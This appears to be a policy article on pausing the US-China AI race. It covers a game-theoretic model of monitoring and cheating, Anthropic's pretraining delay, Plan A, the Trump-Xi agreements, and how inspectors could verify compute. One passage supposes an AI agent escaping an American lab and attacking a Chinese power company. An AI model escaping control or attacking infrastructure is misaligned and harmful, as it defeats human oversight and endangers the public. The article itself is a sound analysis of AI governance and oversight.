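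Gan didn't measure which case applies to China. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that forecasts AI progress. The lag is close to measured lags, but the catch-up time is a judgement about something that has never happened, and it largely determines the 81%. In a simpler version of the model, which holds the follower's own research speed constant, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. So the 81% is not evidence that China would slow down.

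### Slowing down without stopping

In Gan's calibration, a leader can slow down and still stay ahead by putting just 0.86% of its compute into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. This works because the follower's own research is so slow, and diffusion can bring a follower level with the leader but not past it. But at that pace its lead would shrink to almost nothing, and the leader would have no time to react to a surprise.

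The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's assumption that a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe from the leader alone. With the follower racing too, the world's risk is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and puts the freed compute into safety research, the world's risk falls to 29%. If the government instead caps the risk the leader may run each month, the world's risk rises to 97%, even though the risk from the leader alone falls from 75% to 65%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and gives a less careful follower time to reach the same level.

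Even the 29% depends on the generous assumption that the first country to finish makes the other's AI safe, for example by intervening to stop an accident. If the follower's programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. For someone worried about losing control of AI, the strongest objection to a unilateral pause may therefore be that it does little to prevent the rival's accidents, whoever is ahead.

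### An agreement with a clock

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other. The difficulty is that each would do even better by secretly continuing while the other stood still. Gan gives each country these illustrative payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances while the rival stays paused | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the rival advances | 0.6 |

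Monitoring can deter cheating if it works fast enough. Let $m$ be the rate at which inspectors detect a secret programme, in findings per month, and let $w$ be the response window, the number of months in which a finding is still useful. For the follower, Gan sets $w$ equal to the time it would need to catch the paused leader. The chance that it gets away with cheating is $e^{-mw}$. If it gets caught, the leader restarts and both countries race. Cheating doesn't pay when

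$$3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1 - e^{-mw}) \le 2.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{0.383}{w}$$

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by $27m$. A joint pause gives a country 1.5 more than a race does, so it will accept at most $m = 1.5/27 = 0.056$. Together, the two limits require a window of at least 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating takes away more than the pause adds.

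Under Gan's "clock", the window starts at 12 months and shrinks during the pause, although neither country's AI is improving. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. A programme started a year into the pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one started after two years would need 5.7. The window falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and the agreement no longer holds from then on.

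| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower also matches the leader's safety research, under inspection | 25.5 |
| The follower keeps pace without learning from the leader | Never holds |

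The planned pause lasts 36 months. With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8. At that point, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating rival could catch up.

The equation also suggests that the window would stop shrinking if the agreement barred both countries from adding chips, though Gan doesn't test this. Such a freeze would be a much bigger concession than pausing research, since companies use the same chips to serve customers.

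The dates depend on payoffs that Gan says no evidence supports. In the model, monitoring that catches the follower cheating only 32% of the time is just enough to deter it, but a government that couldn't risk being wrong would demand a much higher rate. Inspectors' findings in the model are also always true and public, whereas real governments would argue over ambiguous evidence.

The example depends heavily on what governments believe. If they believed the scenario's own 80% risk from a race, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made a race more survivable. Under that belief, the pause would hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Cheating also doesn't win the race in this calibration, because a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the end of the scale first. The clock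 therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example if a state could use it to do serious military damage.

### Anthropic's six weeks

The closest thing to a real unilateral pause is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining one model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on advancing the frontier.

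StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, from the AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's essay a welcome step in the right direction but thinks it doesn't go far enough.

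Anthropic's six-week delay was a real sacrifice, but it didn't require its competitors to wait. Gan's companion paper on competing companies suggests that even a much bigger sacrifice by one company would achieve fairly little. If one of three companies cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two slow down only partly, cutting theirs from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that held all three to the slower pace.

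The delay probably made little difference to the American lead either. In Gan's calibration, the Chinese follower would have closed about a sixth of the gap if all American frontier developers had stopped for six weeks. One company's late start is a much smaller slowdown, too small to test whether Chinese developers slow down when American ones do.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier pauses at the AI companies were a good first step, but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

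### Plan A

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much a country can achieve alone. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and mostly discusses domestic measures. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries will probably need a deal. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States try to slow China down and resume its own research as slowly as it could without losing.

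Gan's calibration would leave at most a year for those negotiations, or six months if Chinese developers don't rely on American progress. Arms control talks have often taken longer. A pause might persuade China that the United States is serious, but China would also have a reason to stall as the deadline approached.

The AI Futures Project published its proposed deal, Plan A, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as an attempt to delay superintelligence until 2040, force more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race. They would pause in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters.

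A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The comparison is loose, because Plan A pauses at a more advanced level of AI and has several years to develop cheap monitoring first. But it shows why the agreement couldn't set its inspection rules in 2035 and never change them. Inspectors would have to find cheating faster each year, unless the countries also limited their chips.

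Plan A would also make research transparent, which would help inspectors but erode the leader's head start. In Gan's model, that head start gives the leader time to respond. Once two countries have equal AI and equal compute, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is useless. The pause holds for 12.4 months if a decisive advantage requires a 12-month lead, but it never holds if six months is enough. A government that thinks short leads decide wars will find it hard to accept both transparency and a long pause.

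### What Trump and Xi agreed

After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A meeting of the dialogue is due by November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

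The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, the US government could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A government could therefore leave an embarrassing accident unreported without breaking any stated rule.

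The announced measures did not limit training, chips or military use, and they did not include a shared definition of a frontier model. The consultant Paul Triolo had expected the two sides to try for one, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A pause would need such a definition, because inspectors can't enforce a limit on frontier models until the two countries agree on what counts as one.

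In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's view that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding, described by the South China Morning Post, that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither limits how fast the two countries can build more capable AI.

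### The White House accord

Washington has not asked its own companies to slow down either. The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September covers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Gan's companion paper sets out its four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
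4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord has no penalties and doesn't mention the speed of development. It leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later. In Gan's model, the accord can't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. It could make each company more careful, but they would also race harder, which would offset some of the safety gain. If every company in the model raised safety research from 5% of its compute to 25%, capability research would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%.

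Audits might still be useful for an agreement with China. A company that already keeps records for an outside evaluator could more easily show a foreign inspector what it had trained. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results, and none of its layers covers what a government does with a model it has bought.

### What could inspectors check in a military programme?

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI and pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* adds that the company wanted laboratories to have a credible way to show they had slowed down, so that a pause would hold. Missile inspectors could count launchers and watch factories. AI has some equivalents, but they become harder to find as inspectors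 get closer to a weapon.

Large data centres are the easiest thing to check. They are visible to satellites, draw a lot of power, and use advanced chips, most of which come from a few factories whose output inspectors could track. Both countries could declare their clusters, including military ones, and let inspectors count the chips.

Checking how the chips are used is more intrusive. A classified data centre may be running models on satellite images or war plans, and its owner won't let a rival read the logs. Inspectors could perhaps stay outside and measure the power supply, or check that a site lacks the fast connections it would need to join a large training run. Such tests might rule out frontier training at a military site without revealing what the site is used for.

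Inspectors couldn't show that an army had stopped adapting existing models. Fine-tuning a downloaded model can take a few hours on one server, and no inspection regime is likely to detect that. An agreement banning it would therefore mostly restrain the side that complied.

Human control of weapons, the subject of the Shenzhen agreement, may be the hardest of all to verify. A drone that needs an operator's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight. Even an inspector in the command post couldn't easily tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or just clicked "yes" on every target. The two leaders have agreed on something neither can check, but they haven't limited the number of chips, which they could check much better.

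A secret frontier programme falls between these extremes, and its size depends on how much it can learn from the leader. In Gan's calibration, the follower needs only about 1.7% of the leader's compute for its own research, assuming equally good methods. If the leader used a million chips, the follower would need 17,000, which draw roughly 17 megawatts. A programme of that size would be much easier to hide than a frontier data centre.

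### Should the leader close the leaks first?

Closing leaks would mean the follower needed a bigger secret programme. Without diffusion, it would need about 8.6% of the leader's compute to catch up in the same 12 months. That is five times as many chips, or 86,000 in the example, which would be much easier for inspectors to find.

Ending diffusion could also give an agreement more time. The formula in Gan's appendix implies that, if nothing else changed, the pause would hold until about month 26 instead of month 18.9. Stopping smuggling would help in a more practical way, because inspectors can't verify a country's declaration if nobody knows how many chips it has. At $30,000 each, the estimated $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in China would amount to more than 300,000 chips. Leaving a twentieth of them undeclared would be enough to supply a secret programme of 17,000 chips.

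But a follower that can copy less may do more research itself. Gan finds that a 10% cut in diffusion adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time, and that a similar increase in the follower's own research shortens it by about as much. If the follower shifts effort from copying to research, the leader may gain nothing. The follower may even stop slowing down when the leader does, and an agreement with such a rival is the hardest to sustain.

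The follower also has to want the agreement. In Gan's main example, each country expects half the strategic control if both race. If the leader expects 55%, the pause holds only until month 10.8, and at 60% only until month 2.9. A joint pause in this model freezes the two countries' relative positions, which is worth less to the country that is behind, so a weaker follower has less to gain from the pause and more reason to cheat. A leader that closed the leaks and widened its lead might therefore have to offer the follower more, such as a larger share of the benefits of AI.

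Secrecy can also make a treaty harder to verify, because a laboratory that keeps all outsiders out to prevent theft is hard to inspect. If the United States built its security without planning for verification, it might later have to choose between opening its data centres to foreign inspectors and giving up on a treaty.

Recent events are only weak evidence on whether tighter controls spoil negotiations. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they still reached their agreement on human control. But that agreement required very little of either side, so it doesn't show that China would accept limits on its AI while the United States was cutting off its chips.

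The case for acting first is stronger for chip controls than for keeping methods secret. Stopping chip smugglers slows a secret programme and makes it easier to find, and the records that customs officers need would also help treaty inspectors. Keeping methods secret also gains time, but it makes an American laboratory harder for China to check. An American government that wanted an agreement could tighten chip controls now and design laboratory security from the start so that a foreign inspector could confirm a pause without seeing the research.
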